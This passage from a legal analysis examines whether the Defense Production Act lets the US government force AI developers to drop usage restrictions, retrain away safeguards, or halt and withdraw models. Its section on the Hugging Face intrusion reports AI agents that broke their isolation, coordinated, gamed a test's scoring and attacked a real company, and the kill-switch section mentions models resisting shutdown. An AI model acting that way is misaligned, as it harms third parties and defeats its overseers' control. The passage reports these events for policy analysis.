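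That law also required Hegseth to find that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. A week earlier, he had proposed a possible alternative himself, a Defense Production Act order that would keep Claude in use without its contractual restrictions. He could say that compelling a company to work is more intrusive than ending its contracts, or that an order would not have removed the risk of restrictions trained into a later model. With either answer, he would be admitting that the Act was a poor solution to the problem he described.

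### How a later case could settle it

A clearer test would be a dispute in which officials threatened a developer only with the Act. If the developer objected to the terms before the threat and accepted the same terms afterwards, without being offered a new payment or contract, the threat would be the most likely explanation. Even without such a case, internal emails from the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms could show whether their lawyers had discussed the Act before they signed.

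If the full D.C. Circuit overturned the exclusion on rehearing, the Pentagon would lose its strongest alternative to the Act, and its next dispute with a developer would show whether it still considered the Act worth threatening. A signed order would be more informative, because once a court had upheld or blocked it, every other developer would know how seriously to take the next threat.

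## Whether the Act can force a developer to change its terms or its model

A court reviewing an order against a developer would first have to determine what the order demanded. Hegseth's threat to Anthropic could have meant that the Pentagon wanted its requests to Claude handled first, the same Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, or a Claude retrained to remove the safeguards built into its weights. Rozenshtein argues that the outcome depends largely on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The government would almost certainly win a dispute over priority access. It has an arguable case for removing the restrictions and a much weaker one for retraining.

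### Priority access to the existing service

The government's argument for priority access comes straight from section 101(a), which puts defense contracts ahead of all others.

The developer's best answer is that it has no contract to prioritize, and Baker doubts that the Act clearly requires a company to accept a new one. This argument could matter for a developer that has let its military contract lapse, as Anthropic offered to do. The government would reply that the word "acceptance" in section 101(a) would add little if it covered only contracts the company had already accepted.

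The government has the better argument, and Commerce's regulations support it. However, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute. Ward (2025), who heads the Pentagon's Industrial Base Division, points out in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* that only a lawsuit can now show whether Commerce has read the Act correctly. He worries that even large defense contractors might challenge priority orders that hurt their other business.

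Winning this argument would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because a rated order normally leaves the supplier's regular terms in place. The Pentagon would have had faster access to the model but would still have been barred from using it for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

### The same model without usage restrictions

The government would say that Claude without usage restrictions is the same product on different terms, because the weights and abilities are identical and the change requires no engineering. Anthropic would say that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Anthropic's argument has some merit, since a software company may sell the same program under a home license and a business license, and its customers treat them as two products.

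The government has the better side of this dispute, and Anthropic's dealings with the military weaken the company's argument. Its government terms already allowed uses that it prohibited for civilian customers, such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, according to Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, a legal commentary. In 2025 Anthropic also offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. If a company can negotiate a restriction away without changing the model, the restriction looks more like a contract term than a part of the product.

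But that would not be enough under Commerce's regulations, because the developer has grounds to refuse either way. If the restrictions are terms, it can turn away a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment." If they are part of the product, it can say that the Pentagon has ordered an item it does not supply. The government might answer that "terms of sale or payment" covers price, credit and delivery, not what a buyer does with the product, and that terms Anthropic negotiates separately with each customer are not regularly established. Anthropic could reply that it had kept its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons in every version of its military terms.

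The government would therefore probably need Commerce to override these grounds for refusal, which the regulations allow. Or the president could issue the order himself, and Baker notes that a president's direction takes precedence over an agency's. Either way, the developer could argue that the Act does not authorize the demand.

The developer's best argument would be that the president may compel acceptance of a contract only "for the purpose of assuring such priority," and deleting a ban on autonomous weapons does not give the Pentagon's orders higher priority. The government could answer that the power to compel acceptance would be worthless if suppliers could write terms that defeated it. For example, a steel mill could agree to fill military orders first but prohibit all military use of the steel, and a court would probably reject that term. Anthropic's restrictions ruled out only two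 kinds of use and left the military with a working product, so a court could distinguish them from the steel mill's.

The allocation power gives the government a better argument, because it lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate. He could allocate the Defense Department access to Claude on the condition that the department may use the model for any lawful purpose. Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein quotes, does not consider either side's argument "a slam dunk."

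A developer could answer that allocating means dividing up a limited supply. The Pentagon had enough access to Claude but lacked permission for two uses. Commerce's regulations also allow allocation only for needs that rated orders cannot meet, so the president might have to act directly. The developer could add that "conditions" means limits on whoever receives the goods, such as a rule that a factory may use its aluminum only for aircraft. Here the Pentagon would receive the service and remove limits on itself.

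The developer has the better argument under the priority power. The allocation question is close, because the allocation power is worded more broadly, which helps the government, but the facts fit an allocation poorly.

Even if the government won completely, an order removing Anthropic's contract terms would probably leave the statutes on surveillance in force. Congress usually says that a law applies "notwithstanding any other law" when it wants that law to override others, and Baker notes that the Act contains no such general statement. The model might also still refuse some requests because of its training.

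### A model retrained to remove its safeguards

For retraining, the government's best argument begins with a definition. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, "services" includes any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. The argument has four steps:

1. The president designates advanced AI as a critical technology.
2. A model is a "critical technology item," because that term covers materials that use or derive from a critical technology, and "materials" includes products.
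3. Retraining the model is part of its development, so it is a service.
4. The president may allocate services, so he may direct the developer to retrain.

The government can also point to the Act's text, which lets the president require anyone he finds "capable" of performing a contract to accept it, and does not mention what the company usually sells. A developer that trained safeguards into a model can presumably train some of them out. The government can also cite Claude Gov, which Anthropic had already made and which Mondaq describes as fine-tuned for national security work. A company that adapts its models for the military will find it harder to argue that retraining is not a service it performs.

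The developer would dispute the fourth step. Defining something as a service does not oblige anyone to provide it. The president can divide up engineering work that a company offers to customers, but "allocate" is a much less natural word for making a company do work that it has never offered and does not want to do. Title III also supports the developer. It lets the government pay companies to produce defense goods that have no general market, which suggests that Congress meant to get new products mainly by paying for them. Baker's view that Congress should have clearly stated any duty to supply unfamiliar products helps the developer as well.

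The developer would say that the retrained model is an "item not supplied" under the regulations. Mondaq's commentary supports this, arguing that trained-in safeguards shape how a model reasons, so removing them produces a fundamentally different system that behaves unpredictably in high-stakes settings. That is probably too sweeping, since removing a single refusal may change little else. But the argument would become more convincing the more safeguards the government wanted removed.

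Retraining is also hard to specify in an order. An order for steel can state a grade and a thickness, but an order for a model "without safeguards" does not define when the retraining is finished. The Pentagon could require the model to answer at least 98 of 100 sample requests, but a model trained to pass that test might still refuse a soldier's next request. A judge would hesitate to punish a company for failing to meet an undefined standard.

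The developer has the stronger case on retraining. That case would be weaker if the developer already sold customized versions with the same safeguards removed, and stronger if it had never customized a model for anyone.

### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

The developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. The government had collected more than $200 billion by the time the justices ruled the tariffs unlawful, 6–3, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

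Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress would not have handed over such a power in vague language, and that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. He also gave weight to the fact that no president had used the 1977 law to impose a tariff in its first half century. A developer could make much the same arguments against using the Defense Production Act to force changes to an AI model.

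The government would reply that the Defense Production Act, unlike the tariff law, is explicitly about compelling companies. That difference helps only somewhat, because the 1977 tariff law also lets the president "direct and compel" certain transactions, and the Court still rejected the tariffs. Six justices agreed that each verb in the law authorized a distinct kind of action and that none covered raising revenue. By the same reasoning, an express power to make a company accept a contract does not automatically include a power to redesign its product.

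The doctrine therefore does not apply to an order for priority access, which Congress specifically authorized. It applies only in part to an order to drop usage restrictions, because Congress included the phrase "upon such conditions" in the Act. An order to retrain a model is the most vulnerable to the doctrine, because the Act never mentions making a company redesign its product against its wishes.

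The government could also argue that the question isn't major. Ward infers from earlier cases that a program costing around $50 billion would trigger the doctrine, and Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million. But in the tariff case Roberts looked at the power the president was claiming, and a power to dictate the design of any product with a military use would be enormous even if the first order under it were small.

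The major questions doctrine may also have less support on the Court than the tariff result suggests. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts in relying on it. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, dissented and would not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs and national security (Del Terzo 2026, *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*). A developer that relied on the doctrine alone might therefore start with three sympathetic justices and three opposed. It would do better to begin with the argument that the president may compel acceptance only to assure priority, because that argument does not depend on the doctrine.

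Gorsuch and Barrett also disagree about how the doctrine works. Barrett treats it as part of reading a statute in context, so she might give weight to the Act's long history of military procurement. On Del Terzo's reading, Gorsuch asks whether the president would have any power of his own to act without the statute. Del Terzo thinks this makes the Defense Production Act's review of foreign investments easier to defend than the tariffs, because the president has his own responsibility for military readiness. The government would make the same argument about military AI. But the president's power to command how soldiers use their existing tools does not obviously let him force a private company to build a new one. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

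### The Apple cases

The closest modern comparison to forced retraining comes from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. Apple would have had to have its own engineers weaken a protection it had built, much as Anthropic would if forced to retrain Claude. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, saying that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer," Rozenshtein reports.

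In its case against Apple, the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. That Act fills gaps in procedure and does not itself empower the government to make companies produce things. The Defense Production Act does, and it also provides for payment and sets rules for contracts. The government would therefore start from a stronger position against an AI developer than the FBI had against Apple.

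The Apple cases are still useful to developers because they show that a judge may distinguish between making a company help and making it undo its own design. In 2021, Baker wrote that the Apple litigation might be both "the model and the deterrent" for lawsuits over using the Defense Production Act for AI.

### Whether retraining would compel speech

If the Act did authorize retraining, a developer could argue that an order to retrain its model violated the First Amendment. Decisions about what a model will and won't say could be editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print. An order to train out Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would then make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithms for selecting and arranging content produce protected expression. But Rozenshtein notes that several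 justices questioned how far that principle goes, and he considers its application to AI training unsettled.

The government would reply that a model's behavior is part of how a product works, and that a refusal to analyze a target list is more like a safety catch than an editorial. It would add that the military would be using the model on its own systems, where nobody would take the output for Anthropic's opinion. This reply is convincing for a model that sorts sensor data but weaker for one that advises officers on whether an attack is justified, because the company's training partly determines the moral judgments in that advice.

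A developer would also have trouble combining the speech argument with its best argument about the product, which is that a retrained model is a different and less reliable item. For the product argument, it would describe safeguards as engineering that makes the model work properly, but to show that retraining compels speech, it would describe them as statements of its values. Safeguards could be both, but the government could quote each description against the other argument.

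The speech argument adds little against an order that only removes usage restrictions, because Anthropic could still say publicly that Claude is not fit for autonomous weapons while the Pentagon used it for them. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic does not strengthen the argument, because it concerned retaliation for public criticism and did not decide whether training a model is speech.

### Agent Orange and the unsafe product

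Contracts from the Vietnam War weaken one historical argument for the developer, Dodge's claim in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that the government has never used the Act to compel a product "deemed unsafe."

From 1964 to 1968 the government used the Act to buy Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed to destroy the enemy's cover and crops. It was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, one of which could contain dioxin, an extremely toxic by-product. The military set the formula, gave detailed instructions for making it, and told suppliers to mark the drums with an orange band and no other information about their contents.

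The chemical company Wm. T. Thompson already made herbicides with both ingredients of Agent Orange, but it declined to bid to supply it. The government then invoked the Act and required the company to supply Agent Orange under two contracts, in 1967 and 1968, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *Hercules Incorporated v. the United States* (Schall, 1994). Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996) describes Thompson as taking the contract after the government threatened to draft its services. Thompson had no input into the formula.

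So the government has used the Act to make an unwilling company produce a dangerous product to a military specification. Dodge's claim is true only if "deemed unsafe" means that the company objected on safety grounds. There was no evidence that Thompson knew of the health risks, and its reasons for not bidding may have been commercial. His other claim, that the government has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service, is stronger. The military controlled what went on the drums, but Thompson had no restrictions on use for the government to remove.

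Hercules, another supplier, wanted the business. It learned of the health risks in 1965 and changed its manufacturing process to eliminate dioxin while still following the military's formula. This suggests that a company working to a government specification may keep some freedom to make the product safer. An AI developer could likewise add protections that the order did not rule out, such as better security for the weights.

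Veterans and their families began suing the manufacturers in the late 1970s, claiming that dioxin had caused cancer, miscarriages and birth defects. The manufacturers settled for $180 million in 1984, although the judge who approved the settlement thought the veterans would have found it extremely hard to prove that dioxin caused their injuries. Hercules paid about $18.8 million of the settlement and Thompson about $3.1 million, and together they had spent more than $9 million on their defense. Both companies asked the government to reimburse them.

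In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government cover other people's claims against its contractors. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that when the government writes a specification, it promises only that a contractor who follows the specification can do the job. He added that federal law generally forbids officials to make open-ended commitments to cover such claims. Thompson, one of the contractors, argued that because the government had compelled it to produce, the government must have agreed to protect it. Rehnquist rejected that argument, writing that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity."

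The immunity in section 707 may be narrow. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that it protects a company only from claims by customers whose orders the government has displaced, and the appeals court agreed. If they were right, it would not protect a developer from a lawsuit by the family of someone killed by a model that the government had ordered the developer to retrain.

The developer's better protection would be the government contractor defense, which courts developed separately from the Act. It shields a company that followed the government's specification and warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. An AI developer usually knows far more than its customers about how its model fails, so it would have to describe those failures to the Pentagon before delivery. If the order to remove the safeguards were vague, the developer would also have trouble proving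 that it had followed a specification.

Thompson complied with the order and later sued over money, so no court decided whether the Act had authorized the order. That makes the episode a weak legal precedent, but the government could still cite it against the claim that no company has ever been forced to make a hazardous product. The comparison with retraining a model is loose, because Thompson had to mix chemicals it already worked with and did not have to remove a safety feature it had chosen to build.

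### Orders to add safeguards

A government worried about dangerous models might want developers to add safeguards, the opposite of what Hegseth wanted. It could try to make a developer train a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, or train out a tendency to break into computer systems. Most of the arguments about removing safeguards apply equally to adding them.

The government could use the same definition of services to order a developer to add a safeguard, since adding one is as much a part of "development" as removing one. The developer could again answer that it does not supply the altered model and that Congress never clearly authorized forced redesign. Commerce could override the same grounds for refusal. If training is protected expression, the government would have trouble forcing a company to make its model either more or less cautious. Safety advocates who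 hope a court will accept this speech argument for Anthropic could later find a developer using it against a safety rule.

The link to national defense is less direct when the government orders a developer to add safeguards to a civilian model, but it probably exists. The Act's definition of national defense covers homeland security, which includes efforts to reduce the country's "vulnerability" to terrorism. Dodge's point about unsafe products would carry less weight, because the order would be meant to make the product safer. A company could still object that its customers needed the abilities it was ordered to remove. For example, a firm that tests networks for weaknesses needs a model that can find them.

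The biggest difference is who receives the altered model. A rated order is a purchase, so its specification governs only what the developer supplies to that buyer. For example, the military's formula for Agent Orange applied to the drums the military bought, not to any weedkiller Hercules made for farmers.

This suits a government that wants safeguards removed, because the Pentagon would receive the less restricted model and everyone else would keep the ordinary one. But if the Department of Homeland Security ordered a version of a model that would not help anyone attack a water system, the developer would train it and deliver it to the department, and a terrorist with an ordinary account would keep using the old version.

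The order could not make a developer give every customer the safer version, though the developer might choose to because maintaining two versions is expensive. To change what everyone receives, the government would need an allocation order that stopped the developer from supplying the old version, which would amount to withdrawing a model from the market.

Removing safeguards for one buyer could also put other people at risk, because anyone who stole the retrained weights would have a capable model without its usual limits. An order to add safeguards for one buyer would not create that risk, but it would leave the less safe model in public use.

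### What would settle it

A court could settle the question about usage restrictions if the president used the allocation power to demand an existing model for all lawful purposes. The court would have to decide what "conditions" means and whether the president can allocate something that is not in short supply. A court could settle the question about retraining only if the government ordered a modified model and Commerce overrode the exception for items a company does not supply. Without that override, the developer could win under the regulation, and the court would not need to interpret the Act.

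The government could clarify its position sooner by asking the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, what the allocation power covers, as Baker recommends. The office's opinion would not bind a court, but if the department published it, developers would know what the government thought it could demand.

Congress could give a more lasting answer. Ward wants the Defense Department to list the actions it expects to take under the Act, so that Congress can rewrite any language too vague to survive the major questions doctrine. For AI, a single sentence might be enough, saying either that a company must accept orders only for products and services it already supplies or that it must also modify them on request. If Congress chose the second option, it would have to decide who pays when the modified product hurts someone.

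## Whether the Act can stop or withdraw a model

Congress passed the Defense Production Act to help the government get more of what it needed for defense, whereas halting a training run or withdrawing a model reduces supply. Title I never mentions stopping a product because it is dangerous. It does restrain companies indirectly, because giving scarce metal to one user means refusing it to another. The government's case for stopping a model depends on how far it can extend that kind of restraint.

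Bullock and colleagues answered critics of Biden's order by arguing that safety testing is part of manufacturing. That argument does little to show that the Act can stop or withdraw a model, because an order to stop training is not part of making anything. They were defending a duty to report, which left developers free to train whatever they liked.

### A directive to stop

The government's strongest textual support for stopping or withdrawing a model is in Commerce's regulations, which let it issue directives requiring a company to refrain from an activity, such as producing an item. Commerce could use a directive to forbid a developer to start a particular training run or to make it end access to a particular model. But a regulation cannot give Commerce more power than the statute does, and the statute only lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities," so the government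 would have to say what it was allocating and to whom.

If the Navy needed a data center to process sonar recordings and a developer's training run was using it, a directive to stop the run would free the building for defense work, which is an ordinary allocation. The case would be different if officials wanted to stop the same run because they feared the finished model could break into power grids, and nobody in the government wanted the machines. The machines would then sit idle, and the government would have to argue that the president's power to allocate "to such extent" as he sees fit lets him allocate them to nobody.

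The government could support this reading with the Act's broad definition of national defense. Bullock and colleagues cite guidance from the Defense Production Act Committee, a body of federal agencies, under which officials may use the priority and allocation powers to protect against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. They add that advanced models may soon pose all four kinds of danger if AI risk researchers are right. Stopping a model could therefore serve a purpose the Act recognizes, but the government would still need to show that stopping one counts as allocating something.

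Withdrawing a model already in service may be easier to justify than halting a training run, because the government could name someone to receive the model. If a model were good at finding software flaws, the president could reserve all access to it for companies that defend hospitals and power grids. The public would lose the model, but the government could plausibly call the order an allocation of a limited service. The 2026 directive on scrap metal similarly tells sellers which customers they may supply.

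### Wartime limits on metals, buildings and gold mines

The nearest precedents under the Act come from the Korean War. The National Production Authority, a Commerce Department agency, limited how much aluminum and copper manufacturers could use in civilian goods. In October 1950 it also banned new construction for amusement and recreation, such as bowling alleys and dance halls, to save building materials, which went further than giving defense work priority.

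The War Production Board had gone further in October 1942, when it ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their miners and equipment could go to copper and other metals. The law behind the board's allocation powers let the president allocate only when defense needs would cause a shortage. Congress reused much of that law's wording in section 101(a) of the 1950 Act but left out the shortage condition. A government lawyer could argue that the president may therefore allocate, and so restrain, without a shortage.

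These orders would help the government if a training run were using something the military needed, such as chips or electricity, but much less if officials objected to the model itself. The National Production Authority did not object to bowling alleys themselves, and a manufacturer that switched from copper to plastic could keep making its product. But a developer could not resolve the government's fears about a model by switching to other chips.

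### Taking away the computing capacity

The government might avoid the question of danger by allocating the hardware instead. Computing fits all three of the Act's categories. A chip is a product and therefore a material, a data center is a facility, and rented computing is a service. The Act's definition of facilities also covers services relating to the use of a building, so a cloud company would have trouble arguing that its machines fall outside the Act.

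If the president decided who could buy advanced chips across the country, he would be controlling the general distribution of a material and would first have to make the findings in section 101(b), including that computing is scarce. He probably would not need those findings to reserve one developer's data center, though Commerce's own rules would still require a shortage that rated orders could not solve. Baker wanted the government to work out before a crisis how far its power over electricity, cloud storage and computing extends.

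A partial allocation would delay a training run without stopping it. If the government set aside 60,000 chips in a 100,000-chip cluster, a run that would have taken 29 days would take about 72. To stop the run, the government would have to take nearly all the chips and explain what defense work needed so many.

A rated order could have a similar effect when the developer rents its machines. The developer's lease is then an ordinary contract, so a military order to the cloud company for the same capacity would take priority over it, without any finding of scarcity. The government would have to pay for the capacity. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 chips would cost $144 million for 30 days. The cloud company also chooses how to make room for the order, so it could move another customer off its servers and let the training run continue.

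Any of these methods would be vulnerable in court if officials had no real use for the capacity. A judge who learned that the Defense Department had reserved 100,000 chips and left them switched off would probably conclude that the department wanted to stop the model. The government would then have to defend that aim directly.

### Seizing the weights or the data center

Seizure would give the government the most control, because officials holding the only copy of a model's weights could refuse to run it. Title II of the Act, which lapsed in 1953, let the president requisition equipment, supplies, and the materials or facilities needed to make or operate them. He could do so only if the need was immediate and he had exhausted other ways of getting the property on fair terms, and he had to pay just compensation.

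The government could try to get the same result by allocating a "facility" or a "material" to itself. The structure of the original Act is a strong argument against this. Congress put allocation in Title I and requisition in Title II, and attached strict conditions only to requisition. If allocation had already let the president take property, he would not have needed Title II.

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills so that weapons production would not stop. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and that it came from neither. Title II was still in force, but Truman had not used it, because the government considered its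 procedure too slow for the crisis.

A president who seized a developer's weights today would have less legal support than Truman had, because Congress later let Title II lapse and then repealed it. In his influential concurrence in *Youngstown*, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The government could reply that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding its use, but that would be a weak basis for taking property worth billions of dollars.

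One seizure law survives outside the Act. A section of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, and operate it to produce what the military ordered. The section is therefore of little use for stopping production.

A lawful seizure would also require compensation under the Fifth Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled in 1951 that the government owed money to a coal company whose mine it had seized in 1943 to prevent a strike. Copying a developer's weights could count as a taking too, because the Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984. By contrast, the owners of the gold mines that closed in 1942 received nothing, because the government had stopped their work without taking possession of the mines. An order that only halted a training run might therefore cost the government far less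 than one that took the weights.

### A slowdown by agreement

If developers were willing to slow down together, the government would not need to compel them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief among AI companies that the pace of progress may soon require a slowdown, which none of them can risk starting alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed a petition asking the US government to support an international framework for slowing AI development.

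Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement among AI developers to pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without asking whether they had a good reason. Even if a court did consider the reason, it might not accept safety as a justification. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. Developers could face triple damages, and state attorneys general could sue them even if federal officials approved of the pause.

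Section 708 provides an antitrust defense for government-approved voluntary agreements, which could remove much of that risk. The defense also covers suits under similar state laws. President Trump used section 708 for munitions makers in a memorandum of June 11, 2026. *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (Roque, 2026) reports that the memorandum covered production capacity, supply chains and other bottlenecks. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the defense industry, said the agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude."

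The government would limit what the companies could agree on. Baker describes the safeguards in a 2020 agreement on pandemic supplies that FEMA sponsored. The attorney general, after consulting the Federal Trade Commission, had to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Only activities that FEMA approved received protection, and meetings had to be public unless they would reveal trade secrets or other confidential business information. An AI agreement could follow the same procedure. For example, developers could promise not to start a training run above an agreed size until outside testers had examined their previous model. The attorney general would monitor how they carried out the plan.

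The Justice Department says a "limited antitrust defense" is available for an agreement on nuclear fuel. That agreement, like the munitions and pandemic ones, was meant to increase supply, so a customer suing over an AI slowdown could argue that section 708 does not protect companies that agree to produce less. But the section refers to agreements that "help provide for the national defense" and does not require them to raise production. A slowdown therefore fits section 708 better than it fits the allocation power.

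In 2024, Bullock and colleagues suggested using section 708 for a pause. Felstead does not mention the section in his article and instead recommends clearer guidance from the antitrust agencies or a new law. No official appears to have proposed such an agreement for AI developers, so the comparison with munitions is an inference from how the section works.

An agreement of this kind would still not give the government a correction right. A developer could decline to join or could leave, and the government could not use section 708 to make it stay.

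### A model withdrawn under export law

In June 2026 the government got a developer to withdraw two models without using the Act. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models, even if that person worked for Anthropic in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

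Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Commerce had sent the letter without consulting other agencies, and that a senior official told Congress in July that it was not required to consult them. On June 26, Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

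The letter's legal basis was doubtful. Just Security notes that Commerce normally uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers, while this one covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

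Even so, the government got a complete withdrawal within a day, faster than Commerce could have prepared an allocation plan. The withdrawal was complete because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that could might have kept serving Americans. Besides export controls, a president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which Bullock and colleagues think might allow the government to shut down servers in a national emergency.

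### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. From July 11 to 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

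Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's August technical report says the company determined on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. The government could hardly have sent OpenAI an order before July 20, because nobody had publicly identified the attacker. The attack had been over for a week by then, so an order could only have prevented another one.

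Officials could have begun demanding OpenAI's records under section 705 that day, but getting them would not have stopped anything. Neither would a rated order, which is a way of buying something. OpenAI would have had until August 10 to answer a DO order and August 3 to answer a DX order, or as little as six hours if the government had treated the attack as a disaster. A rated order would have made more sense for hiring a security firm to examine Hugging Face's systems before doing work for its other clients.

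A directive to suspend the tests would have addressed the danger, but Commerce could not easily have issued one under its own rules, which require a shortage and a written plan. The president could have signed an order himself within hours. OpenAI would probably have obeyed while it sued, and it would have had a strong argument in court because the government did not need the computers for anything else.

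Reserving most of OpenAI's computing would have been a clumsy substitute, because it would have delayed the company's training and its service to customers, and the remaining capacity might still have been enough to run 1,200 agents. The Act gave officials no power to seize the model, though investigators could have sought a search warrant under ordinary criminal law. A section 708 agreement would have taken too long, given that Cadenazzi had pushed for the munitions agreements for nine months before Trump signed the memorandum.

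OpenAI voluntarily did more than any of these powers could reliably have made it do. In *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 account of preparing its next model, the company says it paused one kind of late-stage training on its newest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of that kind until August 28. But OpenAI decided what to pause and when to resume, and its decision did not bind any other developer.

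### What an order would leave running

A stopped training run can be resumed, because developers regularly save the partly trained weights, and anyone with a saved copy and enough chips can continue from that point. An order to halt a run would therefore have to cover the saved copies as well as the servers, and it could not reach copies that a thief had already taken abroad.

The government also could not use the Act to stop foreign developers. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that a slowdown which lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically" could leave everyone less safe. That is an argument against halting only American developers for long, but it applies less strongly to suspending one faulty model for a few weeks.

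Officials would also need the developer's engineers. Cutting off a data center's electricity is simple, but an agent that has broken into other companies' systems may have stolen passwords or left programs running there. The engineers who built and tested the agent are best placed to trace these, but the government cannot use the priority power to make them stay in their jobs.

### The kill-switch bill and a test in court

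Congress is considering a more direct power. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In a report posted by his office, Lieu said the government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, which implies that he does not think existing law provides them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology under state laws and general statutes.

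The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. Their developers would have to be able to stop a model from running and cut off users' access to it. After a serious incident, such as a model resisting a shutdown or causing at least 10 deaths, the department could order a proportionate response. The developer would have to act as soon as practicable, even if it appealed, and could face a penalty of up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

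The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The department could answer that this no longer counted as a test once the agents attacked a real company. The bill also covers only companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model is exempt. The department could order a model shut down, but the bill does not mention halting a training run.

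Without a new law, the best test of whether the Act can stop a model would be a presidential order to halt one named training run at a data center that no defense agency wanted to use. The developer would sue, and the judge would have to decide whether the president can allocate a facility without assigning it to any user. If the order instead assigned the computers to the Navy, the government would probably win, and the court would not have to decide whether the president can stop a model because it is dangerous.

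## Who can check the use of these powers

Section 101(a) lets the president prioritize any contract he "deems" necessary or appropriate to national defense. Some people think an emergency law has to give the president this much discretion. Others think it gives him too much power over a technology that the government could use against the public.

The case for discretion is mostly about speed and knowledge. Congress took about eleven weeks to pass the Act after North Korea invaded the South, and the Act lets later presidents respond without that wait. Officials may also know about a threat that they cannot describe in open court. The D.C. Circuit showed some sympathy for this view in April 2026, when it left Anthropic's exclusion in place partly to keep judges from managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Emil Michael's complaint that it is undemocratic for a company to dictate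 policy also supports discretion, because voters can remove a president but not a developer's chief executive.

The first reason to check these powers is to protect the people on whom the government uses a model. One of the restrictions Anthropic refused to drop protected Americans from mass surveillance. If a president can order such a limit removed, the people the Act is supposed to defend lose that protection and may never learn of it.

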